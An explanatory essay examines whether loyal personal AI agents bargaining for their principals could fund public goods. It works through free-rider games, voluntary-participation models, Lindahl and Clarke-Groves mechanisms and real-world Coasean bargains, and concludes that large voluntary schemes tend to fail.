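# Public goods and free riding when everyone has a loyal AI advocate

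## Personal AI advocates and the problem of shared goods

In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting is the usual textbook example, because a lamp lights the way for everyone who walks past, however many people there are. Since nobody can exclude those who do not pay, each person has a reason to let others pay and enjoy the result anyway. Economists call this free riding, and it is a standard argument for funding public goods through taxes, or securing them through regulation, instead of leaving them to private bargains.

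Since about 2025, several writers on AI have questioned how much of that regulation will stay necessary. They expect many people to have a personal AI agent, software that can search, negotiate and pay on their behalf. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and an agent that faithfully pursues one principal's interests is an advocate. If millions of advocates could strike deals with one another at almost no cost, people could use contracts to settle many conflicts that they now settle by law. Whether this extends to public goods is less clear, because a free rider's loyal advocate would help the free rider avoid contributing.

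### The proposal

The fullest account is Seb Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. His essay is about externalities, which Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, defines as effects, often harmful, that a private activity imposes on a third party, as when a smoker sits next to a non-smoker. Governments usually respond with general rules. Krier thinks these are clumsy because no planner can have the detailed local knowledge a good rule would need.

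His alternative is to put a price on the harm. A personal advocate would learn its principal's preferences and turn them into offers. It might learn that loud music is tolerable on Saturday but not on Sunday, or that a shared car ride is welcome if it adds less than ten minutes. In Krier's main example, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's advocate broadcasts a high price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent decides whether to pay the residents a "clean air fee" or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the price drops to zero or below. Automated escrow and reputation systems would do most of the enforcement. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would use equal votes instead of willingness to pay.

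In one of the essay's examples, a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition within a nanosecond and name a collective price for accepting the pollution. In doing so, he writes, they "solve the collective action problem instantly". He expects the method to start with small matters, such as the office thermostat or a parking dispute, then extend to urban planning and eventually offer a credible path to funding national public goods. He does not spell out how advocates would raise the money. Elsewhere he attributes his own unwillingness to pay for the local park, a neighbour's leaf blower and a factory's emissions to one cause: people cannot easily find each other, state terms and lock in a deal. His argument depends mostly on this diagnosis, which is plausible for the leaf blower but much less so for the park.

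Krier's scheme keeps the state as a "framework guarantor" that defines property rights, runs the courts where a resident can sue over an unpaid fee, and forbids what no one should be able to buy. No one can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen, so Krier leaves such threats entirely to the state. He also leaves it to democratic politics to decide who starts with which rights, and he suggests public funding for the advocates of people who could not otherwise afford one.

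The idea has reached a public research funder. A programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, by Obadia (2026), foresees AI agents as "our faithful representatives", which would cheaply mobilise, negotiate and verify for the people behind them. (Krier thanks Obadia for comments on his essay, so the two documents are less independent than they might look.)

Economists have examined the same questions more cautiously. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the parties to a deal, negotiating it and enforcing it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce these costs dramatically. Software may come to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. Agents also don't get impatient, so one could start negotiating in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027,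 and keep many such negotiations open at once. Agents would also make it possible to use some market designs that have so far remained mostly theoretical because they require more information than people will supply.

But Shahidi and colleagues add that the overall outcome may be poor even if everyone has good reason to adopt an agent, particularly where agents create problems for one another. In their example, agents can write tailored job applications with almost no effort, so each applicant gains by sending more of them. Employers then receive too many applications and find it harder to choose the right candidate. This happens even though every agent is loyal and competent, because applying takes so little effort.

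There is no guarantee that an AI agent will be loyal to its user. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) contrasts advocates, which users control, with "platform agents", which large technology companies control and which act in those companies' interests. The paper argues that platform agents are the default outcome, and calls for publicly available computing power and models, open technical standards and competition rules to prevent it. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives an agent may reflect alongside those of its user.

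Kapoor and colleagues write that advocates do not necessarily make collective action problems worse, but do not address them either. The same paper claims that users fail to organise against platforms because organising takes too much effort, and that advocates could take on some of it. These claims are slightly at odds unless effort and incentive are separate obstacles. An advocate can do the organising for a principal who wants to join, but it gives no reason to join to a principal who would be better off not joining.

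### One polluter and one neighbour

Krier's title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, and the Coase theorem is easiest to see with two parties. Suppose smoke from a workshop costs the household next door $100 a month, and a filter would cost the workshop $60 a month. If the law gives the household a right to clean air, the workshop installs the filter because that is cheaper than paying $100 in compensation. If the law allows the workshop to emit smoke, the household can offer to pay for the filter, and any monthly payment between $60 and $100 leaves both sides better off. The workshop installs the filter either way, and the law determines only who pays for it. If the filter instead cost $150 a month, the smoke would continue under both rules, and a household with a right to clean air would collect between $100 and $150 a month for putting up with it.

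The general claim is that, with clear rights and costless bargaining, private deals reach an efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no change, even with side payments, would make someone better off and no one worse off.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, made the argument with a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so keeping the third means giving up that $3. The steer costs him the same in both cases, and the herd is the same size.

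Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic", and much of his article is about what happens when bargaining is costly. Who holds the right can then make a large difference to the outcome. Galiani's *AI at Your Side* gives an example in which five cattle graze where three would be efficient. The smaller herd would save $150, but reaching a deal costs $200. A rancher who is liable for the damage cuts the herd to three without any deal. A rancher who is not liable keeps five, because negotiating would cost the farmer more than there is to gain.

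Coase thought economists overrated government regulation, but he considered it particularly likely to do some good when smoke drifts over a whole town, because bargains among so many people might cost too much. If cost were the only obstacle to such bargains, cheap AI advocates would remove it, and Krier would be largely right.

Now suppose instead that the workshop has the right to emit smoke and that 100 neighbours each lose $1 a month to it. The filter still costs $60 and is still worth $100, so 60 cents from each household would pay for it. The advocates can find one another and draw up the contract for free. But even then, a household that expects the other 99 to cover the bill can keep its 60 cents and breathe the same air.

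Krier's 10,000 residents avoid the free-rider problem because they are selling their consent to pollution. They must therefore already have the power to refuse it, and the factory pays them. One of them might hold out for an absurd price, but Krier has a separate remedy for that, a voluntary bargaining club. People who want a park, a flood barrier or a stable climate are usually buyers. They have to raise money among themselves, and the factory example does not show how.

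A defender of the theorem can reply that free riding is just one more transaction cost. Vendrov and Stowers, who note that they have no formal training in economics, state the underlying logic that if low transaction costs guarantee efficiency, then any inefficiency we observe must be due to high transaction costs. Anyone can define "transaction costs" to cover every reason a good deal fails to happen, but then the theorem is close to true by definition, and it no longer follows that transaction costs will vanish when search and drafting become easy. Someone would have to show that advocates also reduce free riding.

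### Public goods and club goods

A public good serves many people at once, and people who don't pay can't be excluded from it. A subscription concert or a private swimming pool with room to spare also serves many people at once, but non-payers can be kept out. Economists call this a club good. Advocates should handle club goods rather well, because each one can work out whether membership is worth the fee to its principal and either pay or do without. Free riding is possible with public goods because non-payers can't be kept out.

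Few real cases fit the definition fully. A stable climate comes close, since no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. The atmosphere's remaining room for emissions does not fit, because each tonne a country emits leaves less room for the rest. Shared infrastructure is mixed. Anyone can copy an open-source software library without depriving other users, but a road gets crowded and its owner can charge a toll. Open information can serve any number of readers, but a paywall turns it into a club good.

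Safety standards are the hardest of the four to classify. If an AI developer takes a costly precaution against a large-scale accident, everyone is safer, including rivals who skipped it, and to that extent the developer has paid for a public good. But part of the benefit may be private if customers prefer a certified product, and one careless firm may undo what the careful ones achieved. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, leave open whether and how it helps to call AI safety a global public good, and look to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons.

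### A game with 100 people

Economists usually study free riding with a simple game. Take 100 people with 10 units of money each. Everyone decides, without seeing what the others do, how much to put into a common fund and how much to keep. The fund pays every person 0.05 units for each unit in it, whoever put it there:

payoff = 10 − own contribution + 0.05 × total contributions

Each unit in the fund is worth 0.05 units to each of the 100 people, or 5 units in total. If everyone gives everything, the fund holds 1,000 units and each person ends with 50. If nobody gives anything, each person keeps the 10 units they started with.

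Now look at one person's choice. A unit that she gives costs her 1 and returns 0.05 to her, a loss of 0.95. Giving all 10 therefore costs her 9.5 on balance, and this figure does not depend on what anyone else does:

| Number of others who give all 10 | Her payoff if she gives 10 | Her payoff if she gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 35 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 |

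The lone free rider in the top row gets 59.5, and the 99 contributors get 49.5 each instead of 50. The group loses 40 units in total, but each contributor loses only half a unit. In the bottom row, everyone keeps everything and ends with 10. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own.

If the 100 people were replaced by 100 advocates who understood their principals' interests perfectly and made no arithmetic mistakes, each advocate would find that giving nothing is better by 9.5, whatever the others do, as the table shows. An advocate that contributed anyway would be failing its principal. If anything, good representation makes the outcome a little worse, because it removes the contributions that people might have made out of confusion.

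Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, prove a general result of this kind. They study games in which machines act for human principals. They distinguish failures of control, where an agent does not do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, where every agent does what its principal wants but the principals still suffer. For example, cooperation fails when two self-driving cars both pick the faster road and congest it. Their lemma assumes perfect control, meaning that each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always plays a best response. Even then, in some games with two players, two actions each and a single Nash equilibrium, the principals lose almost all the welfare they could have had.

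They measure the loss as a fraction. The numerator is the best achievable average payoff minus the actual one. The denominator is the average payoff if all players could have their own favourite outcome at once, minus the average if all had their worst. In the lemma this fraction can be arbitrarily close to 1. For the game with 100 people it is (50 − 10) / (59.5 − 0.5), or about 0.68. The lemma establishes only that such games exist. How often advocates will face them is an empirical question, but there is reason to expect it often for goods that nobody can be kept from using.

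The advocates are aligned in the ordinary sense. *Aligned with Whom? Direct and social goals for AI systems* (2022) distinguishes an agent's alignment with its own principal from its alignment with everyone else. It finds no direct alignment problem when the agent's goals match the principal's and the link from goals to actions is clear and fully known. The 100 advocates meet these conditions, but together they still forgo 4,000 units.

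Krier suggests that agents can resolve deadlocks of this sort by conditioning their actions on "shared signals and contracts" and so reaching a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended action from a common signal and no player gains by ignoring it. The standard example is a traffic light, which helps because each driver wants to go if the other stops and to stop if the other goes. Signals don't help in the game with 100 people, because an advocate that is told to give gains 9.5 by ignoring the recommendation, whatever the others have been told, so the solution there has to come entirely from the contracts.

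The game leaves out binding contracts. It also assumes that principals care only about their own payoff and play only once. In the game, everyone has the same stake in the fund and everyone knows this, which real advocates could not take for granted. A principal who cares about her neighbours would want her advocate to count their gains too. Repeated play would let advocates reward those who gave last time and punish those who did not. Sourbut and colleagues remark that defection is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, the two-person relative of this game, but that agents with better means of cooperating would not be facing a true one. This is the best argument on Krier's side, and binding contracts are the obvious means of cooperating. But participation in Krier's scheme is voluntary, so an advocate must first decide whether its principal is better off signing the contract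 or letting the others sign it.

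## Staying out of the agreement while others pay

A contract binds only the people who sign it. If the contract pays for a public good, people who don't sign still enjoy the good. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier treatments of the theorem overlooked this problem. Those treatments started with everyone already taking part in the bargaining, but in a fully voluntary agreement people can also choose not to take part.

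Dixit and Olson therefore split the process into two stages. First, each person decides independently whether to take part. Then the participants bargain under ideal Coasean conditions, so they find the best deal for their group and enforce it at no cost. Those who stay out pay nothing. Suppose also that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else, which sets aside the problem of principals who understate its value to them.

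### A filter that needs 61 households

Dixit and Olson apply the two stages to a project that a group either carries out in full or not at all. The workshop filter from the previous section is one such project. It costs $60 a month, and each of the 100 households values clean air at $1 a month. A group of 60 would only break even, so suppose it doesn't buy the filter. In a group of 61, each household pays about 98.4 cents and gains about 1.6 cents, so the group buys it.

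A household deciding whether to join will get the filter anyway if 61 or more others join, so it can save its share by staying out. If 59 or fewer others join, the group won't buy the filter whatever the household does. The household has a reason to join only if exactly 60 others do, because it is then pivotal, meaning its choice decides whether the group buys the filter.

This game has very different equilibria. In one kind, which is efficient, exactly 61 households join, and none wants to leave because it would then lose the filter. In another, nobody joins, and no household can secure the filter by joining alone. Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes that range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient.

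Even in the efficient equilibrium, the 39 outsiders gain a dollar each, while the 61 members gain 1.6 cents each. Every household would rather be an outsider, but the game doesn't determine which households will be. If each household joins at random with the same probability, that probability is about one in 40 in equilibrium, and the chance that 61 of them join is effectively zero. *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* (Healy, 2007) summarises Dixit and Olson's finding that when players choose at random in this way, an efficient outcome becomes less likely as the number of players grows.

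Advocates could improve on this by holding a public lottery to pick the 61. A household the lottery picks gains 1.6 cents by joining, provided the other 60 join too. Krier's shared signals, which don't help in the game with 100 people, would help here.

But Dixit and Olson find that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. In the filter example, suppose each household that joins the talks spends 2 cents on them, whether or not they succeed. The 61 members would then lose 0.4 cents each. A larger group would not be stable either, since any member could leave and the rest, having already spent their 2 cents, would still buy the filter. Each household therefore does better by staying out, whatever the others do. Together they lose a gain of $40 a month, although the talks would have cost them $1.22 in total.

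The deal would go through if advocates negotiated for less than 1.6 cents per household, so Krier is right that cheap bargaining matters. But that margin shrinks as the group grows. If 10,000 households faced a bill of $6,000, the smallest group willing to pay would have 6,001 members, and each would gain about a sixtieth of a cent. In *Public good provision with participation costs*, Conlon and Pecorino (2022) use a more general model to study the fixed costs of taking part. They reject an earlier claim that large groups will keep providing a public good despite such costs as long as each person's use takes little away from others.

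### Two people who would each rather stay out

The filter is all or nothing, but many public goods come in larger and smaller amounts. Saijo and Yamato (2008) study these in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what the parties report into a decision and payments. Since the 1970s economists have designed several mechanisms that lead participants to an efficient amount of a public good. Saijo and Yamato point out that these designs assume everyone takes part, though many economists considered the free-rider problem solved in theory.

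Their simplest example has two people. Each person's utility is

utility = private consumption + b × ln(public good)

where b measures how much the person cares about the public good, and the logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the last. One unit of private consumption buys one unit of the public good. Person 1 has b = 2 and starts with 3 units. Person 2 has b = 3 and starts with 4.

The participants share the cost by a Lindahl rule, which gives each person a personal price for the good so that everyone asks for the same amount. With these utilities, each participant pays b. If both join, they buy 2 + 3 = 5 units and each has 1 unit left for private consumption, so person 1's utility is 1 + 2 ln 5, or 4.22. If she stays out, person 2 buys 3 units alone. Person 1 keeps all 3 of her units for private consumption, and her utility is 3 + 2 ln 3, or 5.20.

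| Who joins | Amount of the good | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 4.22 | 5.83 | 10.05 |
| Only person 2 | 3 | 5.20 | 4.30 | 9.49 |
| Only person 1 | 2 | 2.39 | 6.08 | 8.47 |

Person 2 also does better as the one who stays out, getting 6.08 rather than 5.83. The total is highest when both join, but each would rather stay out while the other joins.

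Saijo and Yamato prove that with utilities of this form, no mechanism that produces the Lindahl outcome can give everyone a reason to join. When all the others join, a person gains by joining only if her b is more than about 1.72 times (exactly e − 1) the sum of everyone else's b, which can be true of at most one person in any group. In the example, person 2 comes closest, but she would need a b above 3.44. With another standard form of utility, everyone in some small groups does have a reason to join, but as more people of the same types are added, eventually nobody wants to join.

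A person might still join if she feared that many others would stay out. Saijo and Yamato calculate how pessimistic she would have to be in a group of identical people. In a group of 10, she still prefers to stay out if she expects as many as 5 of the other 9 to do the same. In a group of 100, the figure is 62 of the other 99. They read this as support for Olson's 1965 conjecture that larger groups are less likely to provide themselves with public goods.

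But the Lindahl rule is rather inflexible. It charges person 1 her full 2 units even though she can do well by staying out. An advocate could propose something better. Suppose person 2 asks her for 1.01 units and pays the remaining 3.99 herself. They still buy 5 units, with utilities of 5.21 for person 1 and 4.84 for person 2. Both do better than if person 1 stayed out.

### Two parties and more than two

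With only two people, this kind of flexibility may be enough. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, model when contract negotiations lead to an efficient outcome. They consider only "consistent" equilibria, which roughly means that the players do not settle on an outcome when another credible one would be better for all of them. With two players, every such equilibrium is efficient, even if participation is voluntary. With more than two players and voluntary participation, every such equilibrium is inefficient in some situations.

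The third player matters because when one person refuses to negotiate, the others can still make a deal, and the one who refused benefits from it. In a group of four, for example, the other three can still sign a contract. If there are only two people and one refuses, the other has nobody left to sign with.

*Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) retells an earlier example. Four people have, say, 10 units each, and a common fund pays each of them 0.4 units for every unit put into it. If all four sign a contract to give everything, each ends with 16. If one of them stays out, each unit the other three give still earns them 1.2 units as a group, so they gain by giving everything without her. They end with 12 each, and she ends with 22. None of the three wants to leave as well, because each unit would then earn the remaining pair only 0.8 units, so they would stop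 contributing and everyone would end with 10.

A contract among three people is therefore stable, and it yields 18 of the 24 units the group could have gained. Larger groups can do much worse. In the game with 100 people, the same reasoning gives a stable contract with 21 contributors, who end with 10.5 units each while the other 79 people end with 20.5.

Ellingsen and Paltseva suggest changing who owns what. Free riding on other people's agreements depends on each person having the right to act as she pleases. If an action uses an asset, collective ownership of the asset may work better than individual ownership. This would change the starting rights, which Krier leaves to democratic politics.

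A defender of the Coase theorem could object that public goods are an unfair test, because the theorem assumes clear property rights and nobody has the right to exclude others from a public good. Ellingsen and Paltseva had answered this objection in an earlier paper about club goods, *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (2011). They imagine two families on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality cable costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The best plan is to buy the high-quality cable together, which leaves each family with a gain of 8.

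Now suppose family A refuses to contribute and waits. Family B can keep A off the cable, but once the cable is in place B would rather sell access than not, and the two families split the value of that access equally. If B has bought the good cable, it ends with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4. If it has bought the cheap one, it ends with 20 − 25 + 10 = 5. So B buys the cheap cable, and A gains 10 by having waited. If both families wait, neither gains anything. (There are many such islands in the Stockholm archipelago, and one of the two economists used to rent a house on one where the neighbour wanted electricity and the landlord did not want to chip in.)

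The loss is small here, 1 unit out of 16, and in their larger model it tends to disappear when latecomers have very little bargaining power. Still, club goods may not be so easy for advocates to handle, because the power to exclude people doesn't guarantee efficient investment if everyone knows that the owners will sell access later. Ellingsen and Paltseva note a possible solution. If family A leaves behind a binding promise to pay 1.5 towards a high-quality cable, B buys it, and both families do better than they would with the cheap one.

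### Experiments and real bargains

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. Players first decided whether to take part, and then only those who had joined bargained over the public good. The results fell short of full efficiency, as Dixit and Olson predicted, but by less than they predicted, particularly with larger numbers of players. This is somewhat encouraging for Krier, since the theory predicts the worst results for large groups. Hong and Lim also tested whether letting the players talk beforehand helped, and found little evidence that it did. Exchanging unenforceable messages may therefore not be enough for advocates to settle who joins.

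Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, got less encouraging results from a related experiment. When the rules required coalition members to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole, few players joined, as theory predicts. Lowering the required contribution didn't attract more members, though in theory it should have. Outcomes improved substantially when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that people's willingness to join depends on how a coalition reaches its terms. If that is right, the way advocates negotiate could matter as well as the cost of negotiating.

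Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier. *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) surveys cases in which people, companies or governments bargained over environmental harm. Its best evidence on group size comes from studies of oil companies that shared an oil field. Four or five companies could negotiate an agreement, while 10 to 12 could agree only to ask the state to intervene. More than 12 could not agree on anything. An oil field is not a public good, because oil that one company pumps is gone for the others, and the companies also had unequal information. Free riding is probably only part of the explanation.

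In several of the successful cases, one organisation supplied all the money. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents raised health concerns about fly ash from a nearby power plant. The mineral-water company Vittel signed long-term contracts with 26 farmers to keep nitrate out of its spring. A single buyer has nobody to free-ride on, so these deals avoid the difficulty that Dixit and Olson describe.

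Other buyers did have to pool their money. From 1972, four governments jointly paid a French state-owned mining company to put less salt into the Rhine. The Netherlands, which was downstream, paid 34% of the cost, France paid 30%, and Germany and Switzerland paid the rest. The talks were so difficult that the Netherlands at one point recalled its ambassador to France. In 2016, apartment owners in a New York loft building together paid $11 million for the air rights next door to stop a developer from spoiling their view. Owners on higher floors paid more. Both groups were fairly small, so it would have been obvious who had stayed out.

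Larger groups tended to rely on taxes or donations. In Santa Maria, California, the city council taxed residents living near a foul-smelling cattle feedlot and paid the owner to close it. Dixit and Olson also end by outlining a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. But donations can achieve a good deal without coercion. One Dutch organisation has used them to buy land for nature reserves since 1905 and now maintains almost 2.5% of the country.

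Deryugina and colleagues infer that these bargains made the parties better off, since the parties agreed to them, but consider it unclear whether any of the bargains was efficient. Nobody keeps systematic records of private deals, so a collection of known cases can't show how often such bargaining fails or never starts.

### Refusing to go ahead without everyone

Advocates could respond to free riders by refusing to contribute unless everyone joins. In the example with four people, someone thinking of staying out would then get 16 units if she joined and 10 if she didn't, so she would join.

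This works only if she believes the threat. If she stays out anyway, the other three can go ahead without her and end with 12 units each, or carry out their threat and end with 10. An advocate that always does what is best for its principal at that moment will go ahead, and her own advocate can work this out before she decides.

The threat is easier to believe if the talks are likely to reopen. Okada considers what happens after three people have signed and one has stayed out with 22 units. The total is 58, against 64 if all four contribute, so they can still gain by renegotiating. If they split the extra 6 units equally, the three who signed first get 13.5 each and the latecomer gets 23.5. The result is efficient, but staying out has earned her 10 units more than each of the others.

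The three might do better by signing nothing in the first round. All four would then bargain from 10 units each in the next round and could end with 16 each, though the talks might collapse before then. If the three expect the outcomes just described, waiting is better for them on average as long as the chance of a collapse is below about 56%. Someone who foresees that the three will wait has no reason to stay out.

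Okada proves more generally that if the chance of negotiations ending after any given round is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once and the outcome is efficient. He applies the model to climate negotiations, where countries also choose whether to join. Advocates that could reopen talks at any time for almost nothing would fit his assumptions unusually well, so his result is probably the best theoretical support for Krier's optimism about large groups.

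It depends, however, on people returning to negotiate. Ellingsen and Paltseva take voluntary participation to include the freedom to ignore offers for as long as one likes. They accept that extra rounds can restore efficiency in their club-good game if a refusal lasts for only one round, but object that this forces reluctant people to keep negotiating. Software may be better than people at refusing to negotiate. If a free rider's advocate could prove that it would ignore all messages until the others had paid, the others would have no second round to wait for.

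Waiting for everyone also becomes less attractive in a large group. If 99 of the 100 households are ready to buy the filter and go ahead without the last one, each share rises from 60 cents to 60.6 cents. The 99 should wait for the last household only if the chance that the deal collapses in the meantime is below about 1.5%. With 10,000 households and a bill of $6,000, that chance must be below about 0.015%. Requiring everyone's consent also gives each household a veto. Hovenkamp (2015), in *Fractured Markets and Legal Institutions*, observes that markets which move resources only by unanimous consent work worse as the number of participants increases.

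People sometimes refuse to go ahead when others stay out, even if refusing leaves them worse off. Okada cites an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues in which groups of four could set up an institution to provide a public good. The subjects were reluctant to do so if anyone stayed out, and on average about 75% of the institutions they set up included all four. Saijo and Yamato mention experiments in which cooperation emerged through spite, although their own theory predicts none. An advocate could do the same if its principal would rather lose money than see someone else ride free. If the principal cares only about the money, the refusal is a bluff, unless the advocate has bound itself beforehand with something like an all-or-nothing pledge.

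## Understating what the good is worth

In the examples so far, everyone knew what the good was worth to everyone else. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) points out that a group with this knowledge can easily find payments that leave every member better off, if such payments exist. But usually only a principal and her advocate know what a good is worth to her, and the advocate may save her money by reporting a lower value.

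Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are considering a $90 lamp for their courtyard. It is worth $50 to Ana, $45 to Ben and $25 to Chloe, or $120 in total. They agree to buy it if their reported values add up to at least $90, and to split the cost in proportion to the reports. If all three advocates are honest, Ana pays $37.50. If her advocate reports only $21, the reports still add up to $91, and she pays about $20.80. But the other two advocates can reason the same way. If all three report 30% less than the truth, the total is $84 and the neighbours don't buy the lamp.

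### Payments that make honesty the best policy

Economists have known since the 1970s how to remove this temptation. Under the Clarke-Groves or pivotal mechanism, the group buys the lamp whenever the reported values cover its cost, but no one's payment depends on her own report. In the version that Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, describe, each person pays the lowest value she could have reported without losing the lamp:

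| | Value of the lamp | Total value to the other two | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $50 | $70 | $20 |
| Ben | $45 | $75 | $15 |
| Chloe | $25 | $95 | $0 |

Ana pays $20 because the other two values add up to $20 less than the cost. Her report affects only whether she gets the lamp at that price. She gets it if she reports $20 or more, and with a lower report she would miss out on a gain of $30. If the lamp were worth only $10 to her, an honest report would stop the purchase, while a report of $20 or more would make her pay $20 for it. So her advocate can never do better than by telling the truth, whatever the other two report.

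The three payments add up to $35, but the lamp costs $90. The lamp is worth $30 more to the group than it costs. To keep Ana honest, the mechanism has to let her keep a gain equal to that whole $30, and it has to do the same for Ben. Chloe keeps $25, the full value of the lamp to her. Together they keep $85, but the group gains only $30. The payments fall short in this way whenever the good is worth more than it costs and at least two people value it.

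The group could instead charge each person $30 at the start and apply the pivotal rule to each person's value minus that $30. The lamp is worth a net $20 to Ana, $15 to Ben and minus $5 to Chloe. Nobody's report changes the decision, so there are no further charges and the lamp is paid for. But Chloe has paid $30 for something worth $25 to her, and she would refuse if she had a choice.

This version sometimes collects too much. If the lamp were worth $80 to Ana, $20 to Ben and $15 to Chloe, Ana would impose a combined loss of $25 on the other two and pay an extra $25 for doing so. The group couldn't hand that money to Ben and Chloe, because they would then have a reason to exaggerate their losses. The mechanism can also charge people when the group buys nothing. Fryxell objects to this in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* and proposes a variant for large populations whose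 government can tax.

### Four requirements that conflict

Ideally, a group would buy the good exactly when it is worth its cost, advocates would report honestly, the payments would cover the cost, and nobody would lose by taking part. Economists call these efficiency, truthful reporting, budget balance and voluntary participation. A group can have any three of them, but generally not all four.

*The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) gives an example with two people. The good is worth either $1 or nothing to each of them, with equal chances, and each knows only her own value. If the good costs 80 cents, it is worth buying when at least one of them wants it. That happens three times out of four, so the average cost is 60 cents.

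Someone who doesn't want the good will pay nothing on average. Someone who does want it could pretend otherwise, and she would still get it free whenever the other person wants it, which is half the time. Pretending is therefore worth 50 cents to her. An honest report must leave her at least as much, so she will pay 50 cents at most. Each person wants the good half the time, so the two of them together pay 50 cents on average, which is 10 cents too little. The best they can do is to buy the good only 75% of the time when just one of them wants it. (If the good cost less than about 67 cents, they could meet all four requirements.)

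The 50 cents that an honest buyer keeps is called an information rent. She gets it because nobody else can check what the good is worth to her.

The shortfall disappears if the two can't refuse to take part. Each could then pay an average of 55 cents if she wants the good and 5 cents if she doesn't. Each still does best by reporting honestly, as long as the other does too, and the payments cover the cost. Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, credits the general result to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) and Arrow (1979). The idea is to pay each person what her report is expected to be worth to the others, and to collect that money from them.

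Someone who pays 5 cents for a good she doesn't want has been coerced. But before the two people learn how much the good is worth to them, each expects to gain 20 cents from the arrangement. Bierbrauer gives the example of a bridge that some people cross often and others rarely. People who don't yet know which group they will be in may agree to a rule that makes everyone pay for it. This is a standard argument for taxation.

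### Why large groups fail

*Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) shows that when participation is compulsory, a public good is easier to provide in a large group. As the group grows, the money left over from a Clarke-Groves mechanism becomes negligible, and in the limit the group can split the cost equally. When participation is voluntary, a larger group makes the good harder to provide.

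*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each person's value is private and carries no information about anyone else's. Under very mild conditions, the chance that the group makes a worthwhile change goes to zero as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows the change is worthwhile. For public goods, the result applies when the cost rises in proportion to the number of people.

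Intuitively, a person who understates what the good is worth to her saves the same amount in a group of any size, but her report is less likely to stop the project in a larger group.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose people's values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the project costs 25 cents per person. The average value is 50 cents, so in a large group the project is almost always worth about twice its cost. How much could a voluntary scheme collect if it also keeps advocates honest? Economists answer this with virtual valuations:

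virtual value = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

Here v is a person's value, F(v) is the share of people whose value is v or less, and f(v) measures how common values close to v are. The part after the minus sign accounts for people with higher values, who could also report v. If the scheme offers better terms to those who report v, it must also offer discounts to everyone with a higher value so that they still report truthfully. If values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, the formula becomes 2v − 1. Someone who values the project at 75 cents then counts as 50 cents, and someone who values it at 25 cents counts as minus 50 cents.

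The most a scheme can collect on average is the average sum of everyone's virtual values, counting cases where the project doesn't go ahead as zero. Virtual values here average zero, so a scheme that always went ahead with the project would collect nothing. Everyone could claim to have no use for the project and still get it.

The scheme can raise money only if it sometimes turns the project down. It collects the most if it goes ahead only when the total virtual value is positive, which is about half the time. In a group of n people this total typically differs from zero by about 0.58√n dollars, and the scheme collects about 0.23√n dollars on average. But the project costs 0.25n dollars each time it goes ahead. A scheme that pays for itself must therefore satisfy

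chance of going ahead ≤ 0.23√n / 0.25n ≈ 0.92 / √n

This is about 9% for 100 people and 0.9% for 10,000. The 10,000 people would together gain about $5,000 from a project that costs $2,500, but no voluntary scheme could collect more than about $23 in total from them, on average.

The true chance is far smaller than this bound, because a scheme collects $23 only if the project goes ahead half the time, and less if it goes ahead less often. With 100 people, the total virtual value would have to average $25 when the project goes ahead, but it typically differs from zero by only about $5.80. The chance is therefore less than 1 in 50,000.

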